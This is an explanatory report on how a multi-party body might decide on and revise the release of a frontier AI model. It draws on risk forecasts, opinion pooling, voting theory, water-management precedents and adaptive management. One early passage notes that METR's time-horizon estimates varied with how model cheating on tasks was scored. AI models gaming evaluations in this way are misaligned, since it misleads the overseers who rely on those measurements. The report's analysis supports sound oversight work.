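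Whether the body has to choose a trend depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard will fail once criminals can download a model with eight times today's horizon. If the body reviews the safeguard every six months, it will act in time under any of the three trends. If the developer asks for a review after a year instead, that review will come too late under the 89-day trend but in time under the other two, so the members would have to agree on a trend. Moving the review forward would probably be easier than reaching that agreement.

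The trends have little track record as forecasts. Extending the long-run trend at the start of 2024 would have predicted that horizons would grow about 3.5-fold in a year, while the 89-day trend implies that they grew 17-fold. The 89-day figure fits recent models well, but METR calculated it after seeing them. The measurements have also become less certain. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by more than a year's growth on the fastest trend, depending on how it scored cheating.

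### Models of AI-enabled cyber risk

A time horizon gives no estimate of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to supply one in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their project, led by SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the financial damage from a success. The calculation resembles the break-in formula, but it includes damage and divides the chance of success into steps such as getting into a network and moving through it.

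The project first estimates each quantity without AI, using past cases and reports on criminal groups. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task on one of two hacking benchmarks. A simulation draws thousands of samples from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses. Each draw uses one expert's figures throughout, and the simulation picks every expert equally often, which gives them equal weight.

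Getting these estimates from experts is demanding. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine models, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, which alone can require 50 estimates per person. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty.

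For the other eight models, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five security experts. The team could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware model. There, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. In the human results, a few very high estimates pulled the average above the middle half of the range.

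The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one model played all five. The logic of the climate formula implies that five near-copies should count as little more than one expert, so their agreement adds hardly any confidence.

Nobody can yet say which group was closer to the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests panels of simulated experts on cyber risk, notes that the quantities of interest are usually unobservable, so it checks the panels against known benchmark results and finds correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. That is encouraging, but predicting a benchmark score is a different task from predicting how many criminals will attack. A track record may also be slow to build. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that attackers adapt to new defences, so models built on past data quickly become obsolete.

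Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They also left out the developer's safeguards and any improvement in defences, both of which would matter to a deployment body. The models are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If the developer and the hospitals disagree about total losses by a factor of ten, the models' breakdown of losses can show whether they differ on the number of attackers or on the damage from each attack, and a break-even calculation can show whether the difference matters.

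### Biorisk forecasts and two errors in opposite directions

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about accidental and deliberate human-caused epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

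At 0.3% a year, the average wait for one such epidemic would be more than 300 years, so nobody can check these estimates directly. But some of the forecasts behind them can already be checked. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The next check had the opposite result. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. To test whether language models helped, it gave some participants only the internet and others the internet plus several models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

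| | Success with internet only | Success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had underestimated how well models would do on a test and overestimated how much they would help a beginner in the lab. Raising all the experts' figures to correct the first error would have made the second one worse. The trial also used models that are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence of what current ones would do.

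The table is weak evidence for giving superforecasters more weight than virologists, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Weighting by accuracy would not have changed the forecast much either. The 15 people with the best scores on the trial gave a median probability of 0.18% for a major outbreak in 2028, against 0.3% for everyone. Even those 15 disagreed widely about that risk, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

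For some decisions this doesn't matter. The $50 million safeguard against a $100 billion loss breaks even at a probability of 0.05%. The experts thought that expert-level AI would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, so the safeguard would be worth buying even if they had overstated the increase twentyfold. However, that increase covers all such models together, and one developer's model would account for a smaller share.

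### How a party can move the pooled figure

*Opinion pooling* combines several people's probabilities into one set, and the pooling method can determine who gains from a false report. The simplest method averages the probabilities. Another takes the geometric mean, which for each future is the cube root of the product of the three parties' probabilities, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

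An advantage of the geometric mean is that the parties get the same answer whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating on new test results, as long as they agree on how likely those results were in each future. Ordinary averaging does not guarantee this.

Here are both methods applied to the payoff table, first with honest reports and then with two false ones. In the first false report, the developer lowers its stated chance of bad failure from 1% to 0.1% and raises "safeguards hold" to 90.9%. In the second, the affected groups claim 90% for bad failure and 5% for each of the other futures. Values are in billions of dollars.

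| Reports | Method | Pooled chance of bad failure | Broad | Staged | Vetted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Average | 13.7% | 0.81 | **4.16** | 2.26 |
| All honest | Geometric mean | 7.7% | 3.76 | **5.05** | 2.49 |
| Developer understates | Average | 13.4% | 0.96 | **4.21** | 2.27 |
| Developer understates | Geometric mean | 3.7% | **5.65** | 5.61 | 2.64 |
| Affected groups exaggerate | Average | 33.7% | −8.19 | 1.50 | **1.54** |
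| Affected groups exaggerate | Geometric mean | 19.0% | −1.76 | **3.40** | 2.05 |

The developer's tenfold cut lowers its estimate by only 0.9 percentage points, so the average falls by only 0.3 points. The geometric mean falls much further because it responds to ratios, and a report of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the other parties reported. The average is more vulnerable to high reports. A party can't lower it very far but can raise it a lot, and the affected groups' exaggeration is just enough to bring about vetted release.

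A false report of this size is difficult to detect because nobody could prove that the developer believed 1% when it wrote 0.1%. Banks that use internal models to calculate their own risks have faced a similar temptation. The body could use the median, which stays at 10% for bad failure under both false reports. With three parties, though, the median is just the middle party's estimate, and using it means ignoring a member who has good reason to be alarmed.

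A better protection is to repeat the calculation with each party left out. With honest reports and ordinary averages, staged release scores highest all three times, though it beats broad release by only 5.60 to 5.51 when the affected groups are left out. If the choice had changed, the members would know whose estimate it depended on and could ask for the evidence behind it. They should also submit their probabilities before anyone fills in the payoffs, so that it is harder to work out which lie would help.

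### Why scoring fails for rare events

The usual way to encourage honest forecasts is to score them. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *r* expects a score of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is lowest when *r* = *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* when honest reporting gives the best expected score.

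The incentive to report honestly is very small for rare events. Reporting *r* when it believes *p* worsens a developer's expected score by (*r* − *p*)², so a developer that believes 1% and reports 0.1% expects to lose only 0.00008 points. In the payoff table, the same lie could get it a broad release, which by the developer's own odds is worth $1.93 billion more than a staged release.

A forecaster who deliberately understates the risk of a disaster will usually score better than an honest one. If the true chance is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that nothing happens in 20 years, and then a forecast of 0.1% scores better than a forecast of 1%. A logarithmic score penalizes the lie much more severely if the disaster occurs, but it still gives the lower forecast a better score in every year without one. By the 3/*n* rule, the body would need about 300 comparable cases without a disaster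 before it could reject the honest figure of 1%. No one will see 300 comparable releases of frontier models, and a bad score would be a trivial penalty after a disaster.

Members can still score forecasts of the more common events that lead up to a disaster. Within months of a staged release, they will know how many people tried to misuse the model, how many skilled testers got past the safeguards and how many flaws maintainers had to patch. If a party was wrong about all of these by a factor of ten, the others have a reason to discount its estimate for the disaster itself. Accurate forecasts should earn a party some trust, but the biorisk trial suggests only a modest amount.

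## Reaching a group decision

Members who accept the same forecasts can still want different releases, because they disagree about how many missed diagnoses are as bad as a day of hospital closure. The body has to combine these judgements into one decision. Every method of combining them favours somebody, and some methods let a party gain by misstating what it wants.

### Swing weighting

A common method scores each option *a* as V(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ(*a*), where *v*ᵢ(*a*) is the option's result on indicator *i*, rescaled so that the worst result among the options is 0 and the best is 1. The criterion weight *w*ᵢ determines how much that indicator counts, and the weights add up to 1.

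Asking how important each indicator is does not give definite weights, because the question leaves out how much is at stake. Most people would call open hospitals more important than a developer's revenue, but few would give up $700 million to prevent an hour's closure.

In swing weighting, each member scores the value of moving each indicator from its worst result to its best. She imagines an option with the worst result on every indicator and picks the indicator she would most like to move to its best result. She gives that move 100 points and scores the others against it, so a move half as valuable gets 50. She then divides each score by the total to get the weights.

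Suppose the body in the hospital case has ruled out holding the model back and uses the hospitals' estimates of closures. The steps in the consequence table are then from 400 to 60 days of closure, from 40 to 15 unpaid hours a month for each maintainer, from 1,000 to 5,000 diagnoses, and from $200 million to $900 million in revenue. The members' weights below are invented, and the scores are out of 100.

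| Member | Closures | Unpaid hours | Diagnoses | Revenue | Broad | Staged | Vetted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 24% | 4% | 32% | 40% | **72** | 69 | 28 |
| Regulator | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 40 | **68** | 60 |
| Hospital | 50% | 15% | 25% | 10% | 35 | **69** | 65 |
| Maintainer | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 10 | 66 | **90** |

Staged release avoids 250 of the 340 closure days at stake, so it scores 0.74 on closures. This score treats every day as equally bad, but members could rescale it. Averaged over the four members, staged release scores 68, vetted release 61 and broad release 39. The developer loses very little by accepting staged release but the maintainer loses a lot, so the body might use some of the revenue to pay maintainers for their extra hours.

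Ignoring the range can reverse a decision. Suppose only staged and vetted release remain, and the developer cuts closures under staged release from 150 days to 70. The body must then choose between avoiding 10 days of closure and gaining 2,500 diagnoses. A member who thinks one day of closure is as bad as 10 missed diagnoses values avoiding the 10 days at 100 diagnoses, so her swing weights are about 4% for closures and 96% for diagnoses, and staged release scores far higher. If she had decided in advance to give closures 60% because hospitals matter more, vetted release would score higher, and she would be giving up 250 diagnoses for each day of closure avoided, 25 times what she thinks a day is worth.

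People make this mistake even when they can see the ranges. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjusted their weights too little when a range changed. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) found that an objective tends to get more total weight when analysts divide it into parts. A party could exploit this second bias. Hospitals could gain by listing emergency, surgical and outpatient closures separately, and a developer could gain by listing revenue from each region. Members can guard against both biases by translating their weights back into exchange rates, such as diagnoses per day of closure, and asking whether they believe those rates.

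Where people can value the quantities in money, *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for government officials, treats such methods as a complement to cost-benefit analysis, not a substitute for it. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management used facilitated weighting sessions before it recommended deep disposal in 2006. No developer or regulator appears to have published swing weights for a frontier AI release.

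### What the theorems rule out

Averaging the members' scores assumes that 100 points mean the same to the developer as to the maintainer. If the body rejects that assumption, it can use only their rankings of the options. Kenneth Arrow showed the limits of this in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Suppose there are at least three options and two or more members, and the body wants a rule that meets three conditions:

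- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings the members hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that any rule that meets all three conditions makes one member a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose the developer ranks broad release first, then staged, then vetted. The regulator ranks staged first, then vetted, then broad. The hospitals rank vetted first, then broad, then staged, because they fear that staged release would let some criminals in before most defenders have the model. Two of the three prefer broad to staged, two prefer staged to vetted, and two prefer vetted to broad. If the body votes on two options and then puts the winner against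 the third, the option that enters last wins, so the chair can decide the outcome by setting the order of the votes.

But a rule that fails for some rankings may work for the ones members hold. Under the expected values calculated earlier from each party's odds, staged release wins a majority vote against every other option. Duncan Black explained why in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948). If the options lie on a line, here from most open to most closed, and each member likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction, majority voting among an odd number of members produces no cycles. A body can therefore check its members' rankings for a cycle before worrying about Arrow's theorem.

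Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a similar result about honest voting. Suppose a rule picks one winner from the members' rankings without using chance, at least three options can win, and members may hold any ranking. Unless the rule makes one member a dictator, a member can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking. For example, suppose three of seven members put broad release first, two put staged release first, and two put vetted release first and staged second. If each votes for her favourite, broad release wins with three votes. The two who want vetted release can do better by voting for staged release, which then wins with four.

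Because the options lie on a line, the deciding body can choose the median of its members' preferred numbers. Suppose the developer wants to start with a million users, the regulator 50,000 and the hospitals 5,000, so the body admits 50,000. The median depends on who sits on the body, but the developer cannot change it by asking for 10 million. The same request would raise the average from about 352,000 to 3.4 million. Hervé Moulin proved in *On Strategy-proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) that no member can gain by lying under the median rule, provided that each one likes a number less the further it is from her ideal in either direction.

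Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered a group whose members differ in both beliefs and values. The group pools its members' probabilities, separately combines their values, and then chooses the option with the highest expected value. They proved that if this procedure must work for any beliefs and values, keep any probability that everyone shares, and never choose an option when everyone prefers another, then it must take its probabilities from a single member.

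Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) without assuming that the body combines beliefs and values separately. If the members' probabilities and values differ enough, a group that maximises expected value and always follows its members' unanimous preferences must adopt one member's preferences. If the members agree on probabilities, the group can instead use a weighted sum of their values. Resolving a factual dispute therefore makes a fair decision easier to reach, even if nobody's values change.

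### Unanimous for opposite reasons

The clash between expected value and unanimity matters less if some unanimous preferences don't deserve to be followed. Suppose a developer offers to release a model and publish a count of the incidents it causes. A low count would help the developer win looser rules, while a high one would bring the affected groups compensation and stronger protection. These are invented payoffs, after subtracting any harm:

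| | Few incidents | Many incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | +5 | −20 |
| Affected groups | −10 | +5 |
| Total | −5 | −15 |

The developer puts the chance of many incidents at 10%, so it expects a payoff of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. The affected groups put it at 90% and expect 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Both vote for the release, but no single probability *p* of many incidents would lead both to approve. The developer's expected payoff is 5 − 25*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 20%, while the affected groups' is 15*p* − 10, which is positive only if *p* is above about 67%. They are in effect betting against each other, and their combined payoff is negative whether there are few incidents or many.

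*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) calls this spurious unanimity. Its example is two men who agree to a duel because each is confident of winning. The paper proposes that a group should have to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this weaker condition, the group can maximise expected value without a dictator by using a weighted average of the members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their values. Averaging 10% and 90% equally gives 50%, and the expected loss is then 7.5 for the developer and 2.5 for the affected groups.

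Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) offer a more practical test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Each member must prefer the option given her own beliefs, and there must be at least one probability *p* at which everyone would gain. Members could apply the test in minutes by writing down the range of *p* in which they would still vote yes and checking whether the ranges overlap.

The representatives are betting with the safety of patients and workers who may not share their confidence. This weakens the objection that adults may bet with their own money and that a body should not overrule two parties who both want a deal. The body could also keep the incident count and remove the bet by fixing the level of compensation and protection before anyone knows the result.

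### Rival worldviews and a landslide in Italy

Agreement can be real even when people reach it for different reasons. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) used robust decision-making to look for plans that people with conflicting outlooks could each support. It simulated a lakeside society whose economy pollutes the lake. Three worldviews, which anthropologists call hierarchist, individualist and egalitarian, supplied different assumptions about the lake and measures of success.

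Lempert and Turner first looked for the best strategies under each worldview. They then tested what would happen if a group followed its preferred strategy but another group's beliefs were correct. They call the resulting grid a utopia–dystopia matrix. The earlier payoff table allows a simpler version of this comparison. Staged release is at most $1.93 billion below the best option on anyone's odds, whereas broad release is about $10 billion below it on the affected groups' odds. The same check would have shown the problem with the bet over incidents, since the developer would expect to lose 17.5 on the affected groups' odds, and the affected groups would expect to lose 8.5 on the developer's odds.

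Lempert and Turner's study was a demonstration without real parties, and its results may depend on how the search was computed. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, replaced the three worldviews with 49 combinations of values. When they also ran the search with the original parameters, they got markedly different strategies, including only one for the egalitarian worldview where Lempert and Turner had found several. They used different software, did not know the random starting point of the original search, and stopped after 10,000 rounds, although their own checks suggested that at least 20,000 and sometimes about 80,000 were needed. Before anyone negotiates over the results, analysts should therefore repeat such a search until the results stop changing.

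*On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021) describes how a small Italian town spent three years deciding how to reduce its landslide risk. Researchers began with 43 interviews and grouped the views into three accounts of the problem. The first blamed industrial development on the mountain and favoured parks and organic gardens. The second blamed heavier rain and wanted concrete barriers. The third blamed a shortage of money and wanted a cost-benefit analysis, which might mean moving a few homes. Residents chose the account closest to their own view and revised it. Each group then designed a plan with technical experts, and the groups negotiated a compromise package.

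Linnerooth-Bayer argues that this worked because nobody had to give up their beliefs or their allies. She warns that people who change their minds during a meeting typically change back when they return to their own organisations. A hospital representative on a deployment body faces the same pressure from her colleagues, so an agreement that requires her to accept the developer's view of the risk may not last. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks the utopia–dystopia matrix could have helped in the final negotiation, but asks whether such sophisticated tools might keep some people from taking part.

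### When one party's robustness costs another's

An option that is robust for a group can still be fragile for one of its members. Trindade, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts*, studied water utilities in the Research Triangle of North Carolina, where Raleigh, Durham, Cary and Chapel Hill can share water during droughts. Making any one utility as robust as possible could sharply reduce the robustness of the others. The researchers eased these conflicts by searching for joint plans for transfers, water restrictions and financial protection, and testing the plans against a wide range of futures during the search.

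Gold, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Actionable Compromises*, asked how far the four utilities could depart from an agreed plan before it stopped working for one of them. These tolerances matter because a utility may break its promises in a drought. In *Power and Pathways*, Gold, Reed and colleagues (2022) extended the work to partners who might leave, using a fictional region to study when a utility would do better by abandoning a plan that was robust for the group as a whole, and how much each utility's choices endangered the others. Disaster Risk Gateway's *Robustness Conflicts* cites this paper as the source of its definition of a robustness conflict as the existence of compromises that some cooperating parties find unacceptable.

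*Advancing Regional Water Supply Management and Infrastructure Investment Pathways* revisited the Research Triangle with six utilities and found that common definitions of robustness could seriously harm fairness between them. An invented AI example shows how. Plan A gives acceptable results for the developer in 98% of futures, for the regulator in 90% and for the hospitals in 60%. Plan B does so in 80%, 80% and 78%. Plan A has the better average, 83% against 79%, but the hospitals fare much worse under it. If the body compares the plans by their worst-off party instead, Plan B wins by 78% to 60%. The body should therefore report robustness for each party before it combines the figures.

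The terms of cooperation also create risk. The Center on Financial Risk in Environmental Systems' *Research Triangle (North Carolina)* reports that agreements with adjustable shares often left a utility worse off financially than fixed shares, because they exposed it to its partners' decisions. Hospitals could face a similar problem if they accepted a staged release in return for promised defence funding that the developer could later cut. A fixed payment before each new stage would protect them better.

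### The Colorado River after 2026

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and is probably the largest test of whether a shared model of deep uncertainty helps rivals agree. The rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, were due to expire in 2026, and the federal Bureau of Reclamation formally began to replace them in June 2023 (*Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*). The agency told workgroup participants that the main difficulties were choosing planning assumptions and the lack of an agreed way to balance priorities (*Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 6*, 2023).

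The agency, the University of Colorado and Virga Labs built an online tool that let people design operating rules and test them in the agency's own simulation. Users could compare the trade-offs, robustness and weaknesses of hundreds of strategies. One of the tool's aims was to let everyone explore strategies "on an equal basis" (*Post-2026 Web Tool Overview*, 2023), which should reduce the advantage of parties that can afford their own modellers. For the final environmental study, analysts ran each set of rules against 400 possible sequences of river flow (RiverWare, 2026).

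The seven states still did not agree on long-term rules. In June 2026, during the river's worst water year on record, the agency announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the deadlock continued (Myskow, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*, 2026). The government adopted a ten-year framework on 21 August, with detailed guidelines for 2027 and 2028. Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres), roughly 27% of its supply, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). The four upstream states face no mandatory cuts for now, and Nevada sued.

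Arizona, California and Nevada have since tried to share the cuts more evenly. California would have to save 440,000 acre-feet. KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Water District, which serves 19 million people in southern California, expected farm agencies to provide half of that, but they did not accept its offer of payment. The states sent a draft to the federal government in late November. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Imperial Irrigation District, the river's largest user, was not part of it. Metropolitan's board had not yet approved cuts on the scale required. Arizona's legislature also has to approve the deal, which is meant to start on 1 January.

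The parties' alternatives to a deal seem to explain more than their access to the model. Imperial's water rights have strong legal protection, so it loses little if the talks fail, while Arizona would bear most of the cuts under the federal plan. The negotiators also had trouble winning support from their own side. Bill Hasencamp of Metropolitan said California's river board "got ahead of its contractors" when it agreed to the deal. The water policy expert John Berggren told Wyoming Public Media, in *New Colorado River rules start Oct. 1* (2026), that negotiators on the river have for years settled the broad terms first and only then had to win over their water users.

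None of this proves that the tool failed. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) says the new guidelines incorporate ideas from upstream states, downstream states and tribes. Nobody knows how the talks would have gone without a common model. But a simulation can only show each party what it would lose under a rule, and the parties still have to agree on who gives up water or, in the case of an AI model, revenue and safety.

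### Ways to close

The body needs a rule for ending the discussion, and the effect of that rule depends on what happens if the body reaches no decision. If a developer may release its model unless the body stops it, as under most current arrangements, a unanimity rule lets the developer block any restriction by refusing consent. If the model stays unreleased until the body approves it, a unanimity rule lets any member who opposes the release block it.

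Vetted release, a middle option, could serve as the default if the parties deadlock. It has a positive expected value under each of the three parties' odds in the payoff table, so that outcome would not be a disaster for anyone. The affected groups would still have a weak reason to stall, because they narrowly prefer vetted release to the other options.

Suppose the developers, regulators and affected groups each have three of nine seats. The body could close in one of four ways:

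| Rule | Whom it favours | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus: nobody objects | Whoever is happiest with the default | One member can block a decision or demand concessions |
| Supermajority: six of nine votes | Any two parties that vote together | They can outvote the third party every time |
| Veto on one indicator | The party that holds the veto | It may trade the veto for something unrelated |
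| One decider who must answer dissents | Whoever appoints the decider or has the best access | The answers may be empty |

**Consensus** protects small parties, but it can be very slow. The international commission that manages fishing around Antarctica decides important matters this way, and China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves that most other members support. A body reviewing a frontier model cannot wait that long. Consensus is better suited to earlier steps, such as agreeing on the list of indicators, where members can accept another member's entry without giving up their own.

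**A supermajority** rule prevents a single holdout from blocking a decision. It tends to favour parties whose members vote alike, so it probably helps developers more than affected groups, whose members often want different things. Raising the threshold also doesn't resolve a voting cycle. In the earlier cycle, every option lost to another by two votes to one, so a threshold above two-thirds would leave the default in place.

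**A veto** works best when the body ties it to a measured value. For example, the hospitals could block broad release only while the model breaks into at least 10 of the 20 copied networks. They could not use the veto to bargain over price, and the developer would know what it had to fix. But harms that no veto covers may get less attention. A release that satisfied the hospitals could still leave the maintainers with 40 hours of unpaid work a month.

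**A single decider** can end a deadlock quickly, as the Interior Department did on the Colorado River, though the losing side may go to court. The body could require a written reply to each dissent before the release, stating which fact, probability or criterion weight the decider rejects and why. This is practical for nine members, but it would not have been for the Bureau of Reclamation, which received 18,127 submissions on its draft plan, most of them form letters.

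The members could use different rules for different steps. A decider could approve each expansion of a staged release, because the body can reverse it if the results are bad. Publishing the model's files is irreversible, so the members could require six votes for it, including at least one from each party. Two parties then couldn't publish the files if all of the third party's members opposed it.

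## Revising the decision as evidence comes in

A body that approves a staged release one expansion at a time can correct its mistakes if someone notices them and the members have already agreed how to respond. Adaptive management is meant to ensure that both conditions are met.

### Learning by doing

The approach comes from two books about managing natural systems that nobody fully understands, C. S. Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) and Carl Walters's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) describes six steps. Managers agree on goals with stakeholders, list several possible actions (which can include doing nothing) and decide how they will interpret the results, usually with a model that predicts each action's effect. Then they act, monitor the response and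 adjust. Without the prediction, they are using trial and error, because they can't tell whether their action or something else caused a change.

In the passive form, managers choose the action that currently looks best and improve their model as results arrive. In the active form, they also choose some actions in order to learn from them. Suppose half the members of a deployment body think 2% of attackers get past an AI model's safeguards and half think 8%, so the body gives each view a 50% chance. Under the passive form, it opens a small release and waits. Five attackers try in the first month and all fail. The chance of that is 0.98⁵, or 90%, if the first view is right and 0.92⁵, or 66%, if the second is, so the probability of the first view rises only to 58%. Under the active form, the body pays skilled testers to make 50 attempts on the live service. If all 50 fail, the probability of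 the first view rises to 96%.

At 40 hours an attempt, those tests would take 2,000 hours of expert work. Westgate and colleagues consider the passive form the logical choice when more knowledge would barely improve the outcome. If staged release is the best option at both 2% and 8%, the body does not need to pay for the tests.

A release also changes what people do. Criminals try new methods and hospitals buy new defences, so the figure of 2% or 8% may be out of date by the time the body learns it. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) similarly describes policies as experiments that probe how an ecosystem responds when people's behaviour in it changes.

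### Signposts, sell-by dates and open options

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) turned these ideas into a planning method. Planners track indicators called *signposts*, each with its own trigger, to see whether the plan is still working. Each action has a *sell-by date*, when it will stop meeting the plan's objectives. This date varies across futures and only has to be roughly right, such as 40 to 60 years, with an average of 50.

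Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map. A line ends where an action stops working, and transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another. The plan lists what to do now, what to monitor, and what to prepare so that planners can still switch later.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to much of the Netherlands in dry periods. They estimated that current policy would work for about 30 years, and that improvements would add about ten. To prevent floods as the sea rises, the government could let the lake rise too and build higher dikes, or it could keep the lake at its present level with much larger pumps. If it chose the pumps, it could no longer store extra water for droughts by raising the lake. Haasnoot and colleagues simplified a great deal and offer the study as an illustration. They also quote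 an earlier warning that nobody can prove a planning method works by watching one plan without a competing plan running alongside it.

For the hospital case, a plan might contain these entries, with invented triggers:

| Signpost | Trigger | Action | Preparation that keeps the action possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to misuse the model | 100 a year | Stop admitting users | Contracts that allow the developer to suspend access |
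| Skilled testers who get past the safeguards | 1 in 75 | Add a second monitoring team | Trained staff on call |
| Copied hospital networks broken into | 6 of 20 | Restrict hacking functions to vetted users | Working identity checks |

A developer will be tempted to skip each preparation because it costs money before anyone knows whether the body will need it. But if the identity checks aren't working when the third trigger is met, the developer will have to spend months building the software.

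### Why so few programmes finish

Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed 25 planning exercises he had taken part in over 20 years. Only seven led to large experiments, and he thought only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners could not find a practical experiment. The rest disappeared or got stuck in endless model refinement.

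Westgate and colleagues later found 1,336 articles that discussed adaptive management. Of these, 61 claimed to carry it out, in 54 projects. Only 13 projects compared their results with an underlying model, although the review's abstract describes them as the projects with published monitoring data. Four lasted more than ten years by the review's count, but three by the durations in its table. The search may have missed successes in technical reports, especially in fisheries. *Adaptive management*, another review of conservation research, quotes scientists who also found few successes and high failure rates.

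Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, is one of the 13 projects. Managers there can change little except the release of water, and they have no comparable river to use as a control. Scientists therefore build competing models and see which best explains what happens after a release. In 1996, managers sent an artificial flood through the canyon to rebuild its beaches, and effects on the sand appeared within weeks. Researchers later found that much of the new sand had come from existing sandbars upstream, so managers timed later floods to follow storms that wash fresh sand into the river. A protocol adopted in 2012 uses the measured sand supply as a trigger for floods.

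They had more difficulty with the canyon's wildlife. Larger floods could help endangered native fish but harm a popular trout fishery, as well as the songbirds and peregrine falcons that flourished after the dam ended natural flooding. Experiments couldn't show which species mattered more. Walters warned that a compromise might fail everyone, because a small flood could restore beaches for boaters and still be too weak to help the fish.

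Walters also blames the people in charge. Officials think that admitting uncertainty will damage their credibility, and scientists prefer to fund their own research. Delay is often rational for an official, because action brings immediate complaints while the harm from inaction may fall on a successor. On the Columbia River, power producers were losing more than $40 million a year so that higher spring flows could carry young salmon to the sea. Nobody could tell whether this worked, because hatcheries and ocean conditions were changing at the same time. Walters suggested switching the extra flow on and off in two-year blocks.

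A deployment body will have the same problem when several companies release models in one season. For some harms, it could give hospitals access to a model in random order and compare how often hospitals with the model give wrong drug doses with how often those still waiting do. This would not work for cyberattacks, because a criminal with access to the model can attack any hospital, whether or not it has the model.

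### How early a trigger must be

*Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* defines timely action as early enough to prevent avoidable damage but not so early that it wastes money. The right moment depends on the *lead time*, which runs from when the indicator passes the trigger to when the new safeguard is working. If a body tests every three months and then needs a month each to confirm the result, decide and install the safeguard, the lead time can reach six months.

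An indicator that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a lead time of *L* months. To act before the indicator reaches the threshold, the body must therefore set

trigger = threshold / 2^(*L*/*d*).

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 16 hours on METR's software tasks. The table uses a lead time of six months, or 183 days.

| Doubling time | Growth during the lead time | Trigger |
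|---|---|---|
| 89 days, METR's trend since 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.8 hours |
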